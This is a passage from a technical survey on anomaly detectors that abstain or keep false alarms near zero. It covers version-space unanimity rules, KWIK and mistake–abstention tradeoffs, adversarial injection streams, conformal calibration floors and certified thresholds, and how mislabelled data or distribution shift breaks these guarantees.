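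If the penalty α for each abstention is below 1/n, a single error carries a larger penalty than abstaining on the entire batch. The learner then abstains on every batch input on which classifiers in the version space disagree, as the no-mistake detector's unanimity rule does. When α is larger, the learner risks some errors, and some of them may be false alarms.

### Rejecting whole batches, and faster algorithms

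Rejectron needs a training program that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, and for many simple classes no fast program is known, so researchers have since looked for methods that run quickly. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole batch. If the learner accepts the batch, its error rate on Q must be low. If Q equals P, it must accept with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm about the batch is at most δ.

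In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that a fast method for rejecting whole batches yields a fast method for rejecting single inputs, if both must work for every training distribution. This holds even though rejecting a whole batch seems much cruder. When a learner rejects a batch, it has detected a difference between P and Q. From this they derive a test that does slightly better than chance at telling whether a single input came from P or Q. They combine many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and reject the regions where new inputs greatly outnumber training inputs.

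The equivalence also implies that, even for linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe has no fast solution. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose inputs and get their labels before it receives the batch.

Another way around it is to assume that the training distribution has a convenient known form, such as a Gaussian. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first fast PQ learners of this kind. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) extended them to more classes in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their algorithm first trains a classifier. It then looks for a polynomial that, among inputs the classifier labels the same way, has a much larger average on new inputs than on training inputs. It rejects the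 inputs with the most extreme values and repeats the search. Each step removes a much larger share of the new inputs than of the training inputs, so total rejections on P stay low.

Related methods detect other kinds of change. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert's actions and should stop when their surroundings begin to behave differently. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) address harmless shifts with D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models to test whether a shift has made a deployed model less accurate. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset, and report low false alarm rates when the shift does no harm. Because D3M monitors the model's accuracy, it does not identify individual anomalies.

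Methods that examine a batch have to wait for it to arrive. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) studies what amounts to an online version of PQ learning, in which an adversary can insert inputs into a stream and the learner must respond to each as it comes.

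## What if the detector learns the truth about each case afterwards?

A detector can keep learning as it works through a stream of inputs by sending each undecided one to an expert, who investigates and reports the true label. Under the full unanimity rule, every anomaly then either raises an alarm or reaches the expert, so abstaining no longer means missing it. Each abstention takes some of the expert's time, so the important quantity is the number of cases the expert must examine before the detector can work without help.

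### The "knows what it knows" model

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a model of this kind, known as KWIK for short. They developed it for programs whose own actions affect what data they see next, and suggested anomaly detection as another use. An adversary first picks the true rule from the hypothesis class H. Each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary chooses an input.
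2. The learner gives a label or abstains.
3. If it abstained, it sees the true label. Otherwise it sees nothing.

The detector fails the whole run if it gives a single wrong answer. It must also keep its total number of abstentions below a fixed limit, however long the stream is and whatever inputs the adversary chooses. Unlike the earlier limits on abstention, this one doesn't require new inputs to resemble the examples.

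When the class of rules is finite, the learner can follow the unanimity rule and, after each abstention, use the true label to discard the rules that got the case wrong. Li and colleagues call this the enumeration algorithm.

This algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. It abstains only when at least two remaining rules disagree, so learning the true label eliminates at least one of them. The true rule is never eliminated, so this can happen at most |H| − 1 times.

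Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With 30 patrons there are 870 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 869 times, although the patrons can form about a billion different groups.

Some infinite classes also have a small limit. Suppose a meter shows the total power that three pumps draw, and each pump draws a fixed but unknown amount when it is on. If all three normally draw 30 kW together and the first draws 10 kW alone, the second and third must draw 20 kW together. The detector has never seen only those two running, but it can raise an alarm if the meter then shows 26 kW. It cannot work out what the second pump draws alone, so it would have to ask about that. A learner for such sums asks only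 about combinations it cannot work out from earlier ones, so it asks at most once per unknown quantity, here three times.

All this depends on someone labelling the undecided cases, but in practice staff may investigate only the alarms. Learning theorists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", because you find out how an apple tastes only if you bite into it. Confirming a no-mistake detector's alarms eliminates no rules, so without other feedback its detection rate would never improve.

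### One anomaly among a million patterns

The limit of |H| − 1 can be very large. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) gives an example in which inputs are made of n bits and one of the 2ⁿ possible patterns is anomalous. Until the detector has seen the anomaly, any new pattern could be the one. In the worst case, it abstains on all 2ⁿ − 1 normal patterns before it can identify the anomaly by elimination. With 20 bits, the detector could have to ask the expert about 1,048,575 patterns.

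A learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. It answers "normal" every time until someone corrects it, and from then on it knows which pattern is anomalous. This requires feedback, so Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the true label after every round. That is realistic if a missed fault soon becomes obvious, for example by stopping the machine.

This learner's one mistake is a missed anomaly, so it never raises a false alarm. It therefore meets the requirement for a no-mistake detector, which forbids only false alarms. The million abstentions result from forbidding misses as well.

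The same is true of the login rules, under which a session is an intrusion if it has every feature on a list. With 20 possible features, 184,756 sessions have exactly ten. A rule that lists the ten features of one such session flags that session and none of the others. Learning that one of these sessions is normal therefore doesn't show whether any other is, and a detector that must not miss an intrusion or raise a false alarm might have to abstain on all 184,756. Li and colleagues note that rules of this form can require exponentially many abstentions, while a learner that guesses "false" when in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes with n features.

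For intrusions, guessing "false" means staying silent, as the half rule does. The first missed intrusion gives the detector a list of at most 20 features that may be required. Every later miss lacks at least one feature on the list, which the detector then crosses off. It therefore misses at most 21 intrusions in any stream and raises no false alarms.

The password example is the reverse, with one normal string and all others anomalous. A learner that answers "wrong password" until someone corrects it also makes only one mistake, but that mistake locks out the legitimate user.

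### What each permitted mistake saves

Sayedi and colleagues generalize this tradeoff to any finite class. If the learner may make up to k mistakes, it needs to abstain at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

times. For a class of a million rules, even one mistake makes a great difference.

| Permitted mistakes | Most abstentions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
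| 20 | 0 |

The learner compares the remaining rules' predictions on each input. With a million rules and one permitted mistake, it follows the majority if at most 1,000 rules disagree, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates more than 1,000 rules, whichever side is right, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If it follows the majority and the majority is wrong, only the minority remains, which is at most 1,000 rules. The learner then predicts only when all remaining rules agree, and abstains at most 999 more times.

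If the learner may make two mistakes, the first threshold is 10,000 rules. It abstains at most 100 times before the first mistake cuts the class to 10,000 rules, at most 100 more times before the second cuts it to 100, and at most 99 times after that. If it may make 20 mistakes, it can always follow the majority of the remaining rules, because every mistake at least halves their number.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you must try the floors in order from the bottom. With two, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors you skipped. An allowed mistake corresponds to breaking an egg when you still have another. With one mistake allowed, the best strategy for the puzzle lowers the limit on abstentions to about √(2|H|), or 1,414 for a million rules.

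The permitted mistakes can be misses or false alarms, depending on the majority vote. Suppose a machine's readings are anomalous above a single cut-off, which could be any of a million temperatures. If the machine starts cold and warms by one step a day, most of the remaining rules place the cut-off above the current reading, so the majority vote is "normal" and a mistake is a miss. If the machine starts hot and cools, the majority vote is "anomalous" and a mistake is a false alarm. In either case, a detector that is allowed no mistakes might have to ask the expert every day.

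An operator who cannot accept any false alarms could let the learner guess only when most of the rules classify a case as normal. Its alarms would be certain, but in the password example it would abstain just as often, because almost all the rules classify each new string as anomalous. Many operators would probably do better to accept the mistakes. The limit k applies to the detector's whole life, so k = 2 means at most two false alarms, however long the stream is.

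Counting votes takes too long if the class is very large. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method for rules such as "the machine is faulty if any of certain warning lamps is lit", where nobody knows which lamps matter. If no lamp known to matter is lit, the method raises an alarm when two or more undecided lamps are lit and abstains when exactly one is. However, all its mistakes are false alarms. Each false alarm rules out at least two lamps, and each abstention settles whether one lamp matters. So with n lamps, the method raises at most n/2 false alarms, and if it raises M of them, it abstains at most n − 2M times.

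### Random inputs with others inserted

If the cut-off can be any real number, an adversary who chooses every input can keep picking readings closer and closer to the cut-off, and a detector that never errs would abstain forever. Very few machines face such an adversary. Goel and colleagues instead assume a mostly or partly random stream into which an adversary can insert as many inputs as it likes.

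In each round, the adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets nature draw one from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or abstains, and then sees the true label. It never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Two things count against it: wrong answers on any input, and abstentions on random inputs. Abstaining on an inserted input is free. (An inserted input need not be an anomaly, and its label still follows the true rule.)

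The unanimity rule still makes no errors in this setting, because the labels are correct even for inserted inputs and so never eliminate the true rule.

For single cut-offs, the rule also rarely abstains on random inputs. The star number of this class is 2, so the chance of abstaining on the i-th random input is at most 2/i, and inserted inputs can only lower that chance. Over a stream of a million inputs, the rule abstains on at most about 29 random inputs on average.

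If the star number is infinite, however, the rule can abstain on nearly everything, as it did for the machine with a second normal range for a rare maintenance mode. Goel and colleagues suggest a simple remedy for this class. The detector checks the nearest labelled reading on each side of the new one. If the two labels match, it gives the new reading that label, and otherwise it abstains.

Suppose anomalies have already been recorded at 42 and 90 °C, and the maintenance mode then produces its first reading, at 65 °C. The detector raises a false alarm, but the true label then reveals the second normal range. With at most d normal ranges, the detector makes at most d errors and abstains on about 2d log T random inputs on average, where T is the length of the stream. For two ranges and a million inputs, it makes at most two errors and abstains about 55 times on average.

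### Accepting errors when the distribution is known

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension d, provided the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. Their learner measures the remaining uncertainty as the probability that classifiers in the version space can label k random inputs in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability that the unanimity rule would abstain on a random input.

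The learner starts with k = d. For each new input, it calculates how much doubt would remain if the input were normal, and how much if it were anomalous. If at least 60% of the current doubt would remain in both cases, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave more doubt, so that a wrong answer removes more than 40% of the doubt. When the doubt falls to 1/Tᵏ, the learner lowers k by one, and it eventually follows the unanimity rule.

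Each value of k therefore allows only a limited number of errors, for a total of at most about d² log T. The average number of abstentions on random inputs is at most 6d. With d = 2 and a million inputs, the limits are about 55 errors and 12 abstentions. How serious 55 errors are depends on how rare anomalies are. If the stream contains only ten anomalies and all 55 errors are false alarms, most of the alarms are false.

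This learner does not need labels for the inputs on which it abstains, so no expert has to examine them. But it must find out when one of its answers was wrong, which is the opposite of the feedback in the KWIK model.

Goel and colleagues suspected that d² could be reduced to d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this by combining the doubt for all values of k into a single weighted sum. For any β > 0, their learner makes at most

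d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

errors, and on average abstains on at most 2T/β random inputs. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, that is about 480 errors and two abstentions, compared with about 1,400 and 60 before.

A smaller β gives fewer errors and more abstentions, but no choice of β gives a useful guarantee of zero errors. The limit on errors falls below one only if β is less than 1/3, and the limit on abstentions is then more than six times the length of the stream.

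### When the distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't simply estimate it from the stream, because it can't tell which inputs are random. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues still limit both the errors and the average number of abstentions to the order of √(T log T), or about 3,700 each for a million inputs.

Their learner fixes a reference rule in advance. When the version space disagrees about an input, the learner counts how many past inputs would still be in doubt if the reference rule's answer were correct. It gives that answer if the count is at least α and abstains otherwise. Whenever the answer is wrong, at least α past inputs are no longer in doubt. Each round adds at most one input to those in doubt, so the learner makes at most T/α errors over T rounds. It abstains at most α log T times on average. Setting α = √(T/log T) makes the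 two limits equal.

An earlier version of this learner could give either label, choosing whichever left more past inputs in doubt. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a master's thesis from April 2025, showed that, with a single cut-off, this version could make errors without reducing the number of inputs in doubt, so the limit on errors did not follow. The thesis restricted the learner to the reference rule's answer, also corrected the proof of the limit on abstentions, and obtained the same rate of √(T log T).

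The correction also means that all the learner's guesses agree with the reference rule. If at most one pattern is anomalous and the reference rule is "everything is normal", the learner raises an alarm only when every rule in the version space labels the case anomalous, so every error is a miss and no alarm is false. In the password example, the reference rule can be "every string is wrong", and the errors are then false alarms.

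Goel and colleagues' learner for boxes also makes only one kind of error, which is to place an input outside the box when it belongs inside. If the inputs inside the box are the anomalies, such as dangerous combinations of speed and load, the learner raises no false alarms. With two features and a million inputs, it misses at most about 5,300 anomalies and abstains on at most about 10,600 random inputs on average. If the inputs inside the box are the normal data instead, all of its errors are false alarms.

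Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary chooses its insertions in advance. Under the same condition, Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible tradeoff up to constant factors. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep its errors to the order of T^α and its average abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α). Ignoring constants, a million inputs with α = 1/2 would give 1,000 errors and an average of 1,000d abstentions.

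Avoiding nearly all errors can require abstaining on at least half of the random inputs. Yu and Blanchard describe a class of VC dimension 1 for which some adversary can force any learner that averages fewer than 1/32 errors over the whole stream to abstain on at least T/2 random inputs on average. So in the worst case, a learner that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of ever making an error does no better on this class than one that never errs.

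## How close to zero can calibrated thresholds come?

Most working anomaly detectors raise an alarm when an input's score, such as its distance from the nearest normal examples, passes a threshold, and they have no hypothesis class. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the false alarm rate of such a threshold is usually unclear until the detector is in use. The standard remedy is calibration, in which the operator scores normal data held out of training and sets the threshold to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level α.

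A calibrated threshold gives a statistical guarantee, works with any score and needs no labelled anomalies. It cannot bring the false alarm rate to zero, and how close it comes depends mainly on how many normal examples the operator has held out.

### The conformal p-value and its floor

Suppose an engineer has held out n normal readings, and a new reading x arrives. The conformal p-value of x is

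p(x) = (1 + number of held-out readings that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if p(x) ≤ α. If four of 999 held-out readings score at least as high as x, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. That is low enough for an alarm at α = 1%, but not at α = 0.1%.

If x is normal and comes from the same source as the held-out readings, it is equally likely to take any place when we sort all 1,000 by score, so it has a 0.5% chance of landing in the top five. In general, a normal input has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. This relies on the readings being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, but it doesn't require a good score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat the method as a wrapper that fits almost any detector. With a useless score,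 the false alarm rate still stays within its limit, but the detector flags anomalies no more often than normal inputs.

With n normal examples, the p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1), because the numerator is at least 1. A detector with 999 normal examples and a level below 0.1% therefore cannot raise an alarm, however strange the input is. A level of one in a million needs at least 999,999 examples. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) examines factory inspection with very few sample images, where this limit is most severe. With four images of flawless products, the lowest usable level is 20%, and with eight it is about 11%.

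At its strictest setting, the detector raises an alarm only if an input scores higher than every held-out example. In the opening scenario of a million events a day, a detector calibrated on 999 held-out examples would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. With a million held-out examples, it would raise about one.

An operator can get below the floor by assuming a distribution for the data. *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the noise in each measurement is Gaussian and calculates p-values from that distribution instead of from ranks. Such a p-value can be as small as one in a billion with only a few hundred examples, but it then depends on the extreme tail of the assumed distribution, where there are no data to check the assumption. A Gaussian quantity exceeds 4.75 standard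 deviations about once in a million cases. A quantity with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) does so about once in 1,200 cases.

Anomalies hidden among the held-out data are another difficulty. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually make the detector flag too little, because their high scores raise the threshold. They can cause extra false alarms if they score lower than normal data. At the floor, a single hidden anomaly can stop the detector from flagging anything that scores below it. If ten events per million are anomalous, an operator who wants a level of one in a million first has to find and remove about ten anomalies from a million unchecked events.

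### What zero false alarms prove

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold raises no alarms on n new normal inputs. If its true false alarm rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)ⁿ. A rate that makes this chance less than 5% is hard to believe, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A thousand inputs without a false alarm therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 false alarms a day in the opening example. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million inputs without a false alarm. A system that logs a million events a day collects that many in three days, but a machine that reports one reading a minute needs almost six years.

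Thai and Nguyen prove that, without further assumptions, no non-randomized method can give a 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n trials without a false alarm. Suppose a method reported a smaller limit, u. A detector whose true rate lies between u and 1 − 0.05^(1/n) has a more than 5% chance of passing all n trials, and the method's limit is wrong whenever it does, so the method does not have 95% confidence. At least 59 trials are therefore necessary to show a rate of 5% or less, 29 for 10% and 14 for 20%.

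These trials have to be independent. Sixty readings taken within one hour may provide little more information than one. Thai and Nguyen study a similar problem with product categories. If a threshold must work for a new kind of product, each category counts as one trial, however many images it contains. Their data left three or four categories for the final check. Even if none of four categories produces a false alarm, the 95% limit is 53%. Their procedure never raises an alarm if it cannot certify a threshold, and it could not certify one in any of the 960 configurations they ran. When they counted images instead, it certified thresholds in 37–60% of cases, but only for new images from the same mixture of products. By the same reasoning, a million readings from three machines are only three trials for an operator who wants to install the detector on a fourth.

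### Unlucky calibration sets

The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out examples, but an operator has only one set. With 999 examples and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest held-out score. The true false alarm rate exceeds f only if none of the 999 examples came from the top fraction f of normal scores, which has probability (1 − f)⁹⁹⁹. The rate is therefore above 0.1% for about 37% of operators and above 0.3% for about 5%.

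Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that, with confidence 1 − δ, they are valid for the examples the operator actually has. In their simulations, 100 users each calibrated a detector on their own 1,000 examples. The ordinary p-values kept false alarms within the limit on average, but not for many individual users. The adjusted p-values kept them within the limit for at least 90 of the 100 users. The method also gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate that holds at every threshold at once, so a user can choose a threshold after seeing the limits.

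The adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives a formula for one version of the adjustment. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, the minimum rises from 0.1% to 0.46%.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

Some methods address the base-rate problem directly, by limiting the share of alarms that are false. The standard one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, takes the p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average over batches, at most a share α of the alarms is false. (A batch without alarms counts as zero, so at α = 10% one anomaly-free batch in ten may still produce false alarms.)

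This doesn't require knowing how rare anomalies are, but the floor can prevent almost all detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach consider a batch of 1,000 inputs, 1,000 calibration examples and α = 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is at most αk/m only if k is at least 10. If the batch contains ten anomalies, a perfect score finds all of them. If it contains five, even a perfect score finds only 3.1% of them on average, because the procedure can then detect them only when some normal inputs also score high by chance. With the adjusted p-values above, k would have to be at least 46.

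The anomalies can trigger the alarms on their own only if n + 1 is at least m / (α × the number of anomalies). With ten anomalies among a million events and α = 10%, that again requires about a million normal examples. Reducing the share of alarms that are false to 1% would require about ten million.

### Methods with a stated confidence

Several methods from before 2025 limit an error rate with a stated confidence, and more recent work builds on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let a trained network answer only if its highest class probability is above a threshold. They find the threshold by binary search on held-out labelled data. At each step they calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the answers, dividing the permitted failure probability among the steps. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they guaranteed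 with 99.9% confidence that the network's top five guesses would omit the correct label in at most 2% of its answers. The network answered almost 60% of the images.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, extend this to detectors with several settings and to more than one kind of error. The method has three steps:

1. It lists candidate settings, for example 1,000 thresholds.
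2. For each setting, it calculates how unlikely the held-out results would be if the error rate were above α.
3. It keeps the settings for which this is unlikely enough, with a correction for the number of settings tested.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the method keeps has an error rate of at most α. The user can then pick the one that detects the most anomalies. If no setting passes, it returns none.

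The correction can require many more held-out examples when the target false alarm rate is near zero. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. With 1,000 thresholds and δ = 5%, certifying a false alarm rate of one in a million then takes 9.9 million held-out examples without a false alarm, compared with three million without the correction. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure avoids the need for these extra examples.

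Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of small photographs that should reject unfamiliar images. They calibrated it on 8,000 familiar images so that, with 90% confidence, it would reject at most 5% of such images. It flagged more than 99% of 10,000 images from another collection. The method can therefore detect anomalies well under this guarantee when they are very different from normal data, but a 5% limit would allow 50,000 false alarms a day in the opening example.

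PAC-Wrap (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses held-out normal data to find the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below ε, and held-out anomalies to find the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate below ε. Each limit holds with confidence 1 − δ. At ε = δ = 5%, the method needs at least 59 normal examples and 59 anomalies, the same number as in the calculation for zero errors.

If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs overlap too much, no single threshold meets both limits. The detector must then abstain on the scores in between or accept more errors. On three benchmark datasets, Li and colleagues had to relax ε from 5% to 15%, 25% and 35% before one threshold was enough.

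They also compared PAC-Wrap with an ordinary conformal method over 300 trials on handwritten digits. Both kept the average false alarm rate below 5%. But the conformal method exceeded 5% in an estimated 34–46% of trials, as expected from a guarantee that holds only on average, compared with an estimated 0.1–2.4% for PAC-Wrap. However, PAC-Wrap left 35% of the images undecided, compared with 22% for the conformal method.

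The choice of formula matters more as the target approaches zero. Many certificates use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple and works for any bounded loss. Even with no errors, it requires about ln(1/δ)/(2α²) examples, whereas the exact binomial calculation requires about ln(1/δ)/α. With δ = 5%, that is about 600 examples versus 59 when α is 5%, and about 1.5 trillion versus three million when α is one in a million.

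### When a threshold has no certificate

Many practitioners skip these calculations and choose the loosest threshold that meets the error budget on the held-out data. To test how often this fails, Zhou and Wang generated synthetic scores, chose a threshold using 200 of them and measured its error rate on 5,000 others. That rate exceeded the 5% budget in 49–73% of trials, depending on how common anomalies were. The search favours thresholds that make few errors on the 200 examples by chance, so the error rate measured there tends to be lower than the true one.

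The errors in this audit were anomalies that the detector accepted as normal, so the 49–73% failure rates do not describe false alarms, but an operator who picks an alarm threshold in the same way has the same problem. The failure rate also depends on the budget. When 10% of inputs were anomalous, it fell from 49% at a 5% budget to 9% at 10% and zero at 20%.

Certified thresholds stayed within the budget in all 2,700 synthetic runs, but they often allowed very few answers. With a 5% budget and 10% anomalies, the exact binomial method answered on less than 1% of inputs. On real recordings of machine sounds, where the scores separated normal from faulty machines poorly, every certified method abstained on almost everything, even with a 40% budget.

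The certificates also failed when the new data came from different groups than the calibration data. In a synthetic test with six groups, the certified methods were calibrated on three and tested on the other three. They exceeded the budget in 9–30% of trials, although δ was 10%. In the sound recordings, nearly all the failures came from one machine type, valves. With a budget of 40%, the exact method exceeded the budget in 63% of the runs that tested on valves and in none of the others. Using the strictest threshold found for any single group mostly fixed the problem in the synthetic test, but it reduced coverage from 62% to 2% at a 10% budget.

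Thai and Nguyen measured false alarms directly by calibrating a detector on four clean images per product at a nominal level of 20%, then adding slight random noise to the test images. On one dataset, 34% of the noisy normal images triggered an alarm, the highest average they found. On a second dataset, the same detector was too conservative.

A study of network attacks shows a different way for a threshold to fail. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, trained a small neural network to name the type of an attack, each time leaving one type out, and then tested it on the missing type. The network can't name such an attack correctly, so it should abstain, which it does if its highest class probability is below a threshold. The results differed greatly between two public datasets:

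- On UNSW-NB15, a threshold of 0.5 led to abstention on 37.5% of the unfamiliar attacks, while 55% received the name of a known attack type. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut these false attributions to 0.66%, but the network then abstained on 97.3%.
- On CIC-IDS2017, even a threshold of 0.99 led to abstention on only 17.8%. The network's first choice for 94.5% of the unfamiliar attacks was "normal", usually with a probability above 99.9%.

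On the first dataset, the errors are real attacks given the wrong name, and on the second they are mostly missed attacks, so neither result measures false alarms on normal traffic. The study still shows that a threshold can separate two kinds of traffic only if their scores differ. On the second dataset, the network was as confident about unfamiliar attacks as about ordinary traffic, so no threshold could have separated them.

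### When each guarantee suits

A calibrated threshold and the unanimity rule need almost opposite kinds of knowledge.

| | Calibrated threshold | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | New normal inputs resemble the calibration data | The true rule is in the hypothesis class, and the labels are correct |
| Labelled anomalies | Not needed to limit false alarms | Usually needed |
| False alarm rate if the assumption holds | Low, but above zero | Zero |
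| If new normal inputs differ from old ones | False alarms can exceed any limit | Alarms stay correct |
| If nobody can name a suitable class | No effect | No guarantee |

For images and sound, the calibrated threshold is usually the only realistic choice. Nobody can write down a class of rules that is certain to contain the true boundary between recordings of normal and faulty bearings. A class wide enough to be safe would probably fit almost any labelling of new inputs, so the unanimity rule would never raise an alarm. The threshold also suits systems that produce millions of similar records and send their alarms to a person.

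The unanimity rule suits problems where physics or a written specification fixes the form of the rule separating normal readings from anomalies, but conditions keep changing. Suppose a machine's normal temperatures form one interval, and an engineer calibrates a threshold in winter. On the first hot day, every reading may score higher than all the calibration data and raise an alarm. A false alarm rate of one in a million does not prevent this, because that rate is an average over winter readings. The unanimity rule raises an alarm only if the known anomalies imply that a temperature cannot be normal.

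The two assumptions can also be checked in different ways. An operator can compare new unlabelled inputs with the calibration data and recalibrate if they have drifted apart, though this will not reveal a rare normal state until it occurs. Labelled examples can refute the assumption that a hypothesis class contains the true rule, if no rule in the class fits them, but they can never confirm it.

An operator with a plausible class and plenty of normal data can combine the guarantees. The detector raises alarms by the unanimity rule, and the operator tests it on n independent normal inputs that were not used to build it. Any alarm shows that the class or one of the labels is wrong. If there are no alarms, the false alarm rate on similar data is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, even if the class is wrong. With three million inputs and no alarms, the bound is about one false alarm per million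 normal events, and it holds as long as the distribution of normal data stays the same.

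## What breaks the guarantee?

The proof that unanimous alarms are correct assumes that the true rule is in the version space. A wrong label, a hypothesis class that is too narrow or a change in what counts as normal can exclude the true rule, and the remaining rules may then all give the same false alarm. All three can happen with the earlier machine. Its normal readings so far fill the range from 20 to 30 °C, its known anomalies are at 5 and 42 °C, and the detector assumes that all normal temperatures form one interval.

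### A single wrong label

Suppose the machine's true normal range is 18 to 36 °C, and an engineer mistakenly records a normal reading of 33 °C as an anomaly. Any interval that contains both 20 °C and a temperature above 33 °C also contains 33 °C, so the detector now raises an alarm at 33 °C and above. Every later normal reading between 33 and 36 °C will cause a false alarm.

The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the engineer records an anomaly at 38 °C as normal, the detector still flags only readings of 5 °C or lower and 42 °C or higher, and all those alarms are correct. But with two sensors, this mistake can also cause false alarms. Suppose the normal examples fill the box from (0,0) to (10,10), the true normal region extends to (15,11), and there is a known anomaly at (14,12). A normal reading at (14.5,5) raises no alarm, because the smallest rectangle around it and the normal examples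 stops at (14.5,10) and leaves out the known anomaly. If the engineer records an anomaly at (5,13) as normal, that rectangle grows to (14.5,13) and covers the known anomaly, so the detector raises a false alarm.

Larger training sets are more likely to contain a wrong label. If each label has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a set of 10,000 labels contains at least one wrong label about 63% of the time.

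### The wrong class, or a rule that has changed

Suppose the machine also runs normally at 50 to 60 °C under heavy load, but never did while the engineer was collecting examples. All the labels are correct and many intervals fit them, but none of those intervals includes 55 °C, because an interval containing both 20 and 55 would also contain the anomaly at 42. The detector therefore flags every reading taken under heavy load. The intervals agree only because the engineer assumed that normal readings fall in a single range.

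No rule can always be right when the same input can have different correct labels. If 35 °C is normal on a summer afternoon but a sign of a fault in winter, no rule based on temperature alone can classify it correctly both times. El-Yaniv and Wiener noted in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011) that, in the worst case, such noise leaves no part of the input space where any rule has zero error.

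The true rule can also change, as it did when a new cooling system moved the normal range up and caused false alarms. If the normal range had instead shrunk to 20–25 °C, the detector would miss a fault at 28 °C, but its alarms would still be correct. An operator who knows about a change can discard all older examples, but the detector then raises no alarms until someone labels new anomalies.

### When the examples contradict each other

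Some of these failures empty the version space. If the engineer had mislabelled the reading at 25 °C instead of the one at 33 °C, no interval would fit the examples. A reading of 55 °C labelled "normal" would have the same effect, because it would contradict the anomaly at 42 °C. The operator then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the machine has a second normal range, the rule has changed or a label is wrong.

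For a single interval, most mislabelled normal readings show up in this way. A mistake goes unnoticed only if the reading is higher or lower than all the correctly labelled normal ones. If one of 1,000 random normal readings has the wrong label, the chance of this is 0.2%. Widening the class makes it more likely to contain the true rule, but also makes wrong labels harder to notice. For example, with 20 numerical features, a linear classifier can fit any labels on 21 examples, unless the examples lie in a lower-dimensional space, so a wrong label among them would go unnoticed.

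A contradiction also cannot appear until someone labels an input that reveals it, which in the heavy-load example is a reading between 50 and 60 °C. An engineer who investigates the first false alarm and records the reading as normal will discover the problem. But if the alarm shuts the machine down without human review, the same false alarm can recur indefinitely.

### Allowing for a few wrong labels

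One repair is to stop discarding a rule after a single error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2022) studies training sets that an attacker may have corrupted. Its learner attaches a number k to each prediction. The prediction is certain to be correct if the true rule is in the class and at most k training examples are corrupted, as *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) explains.

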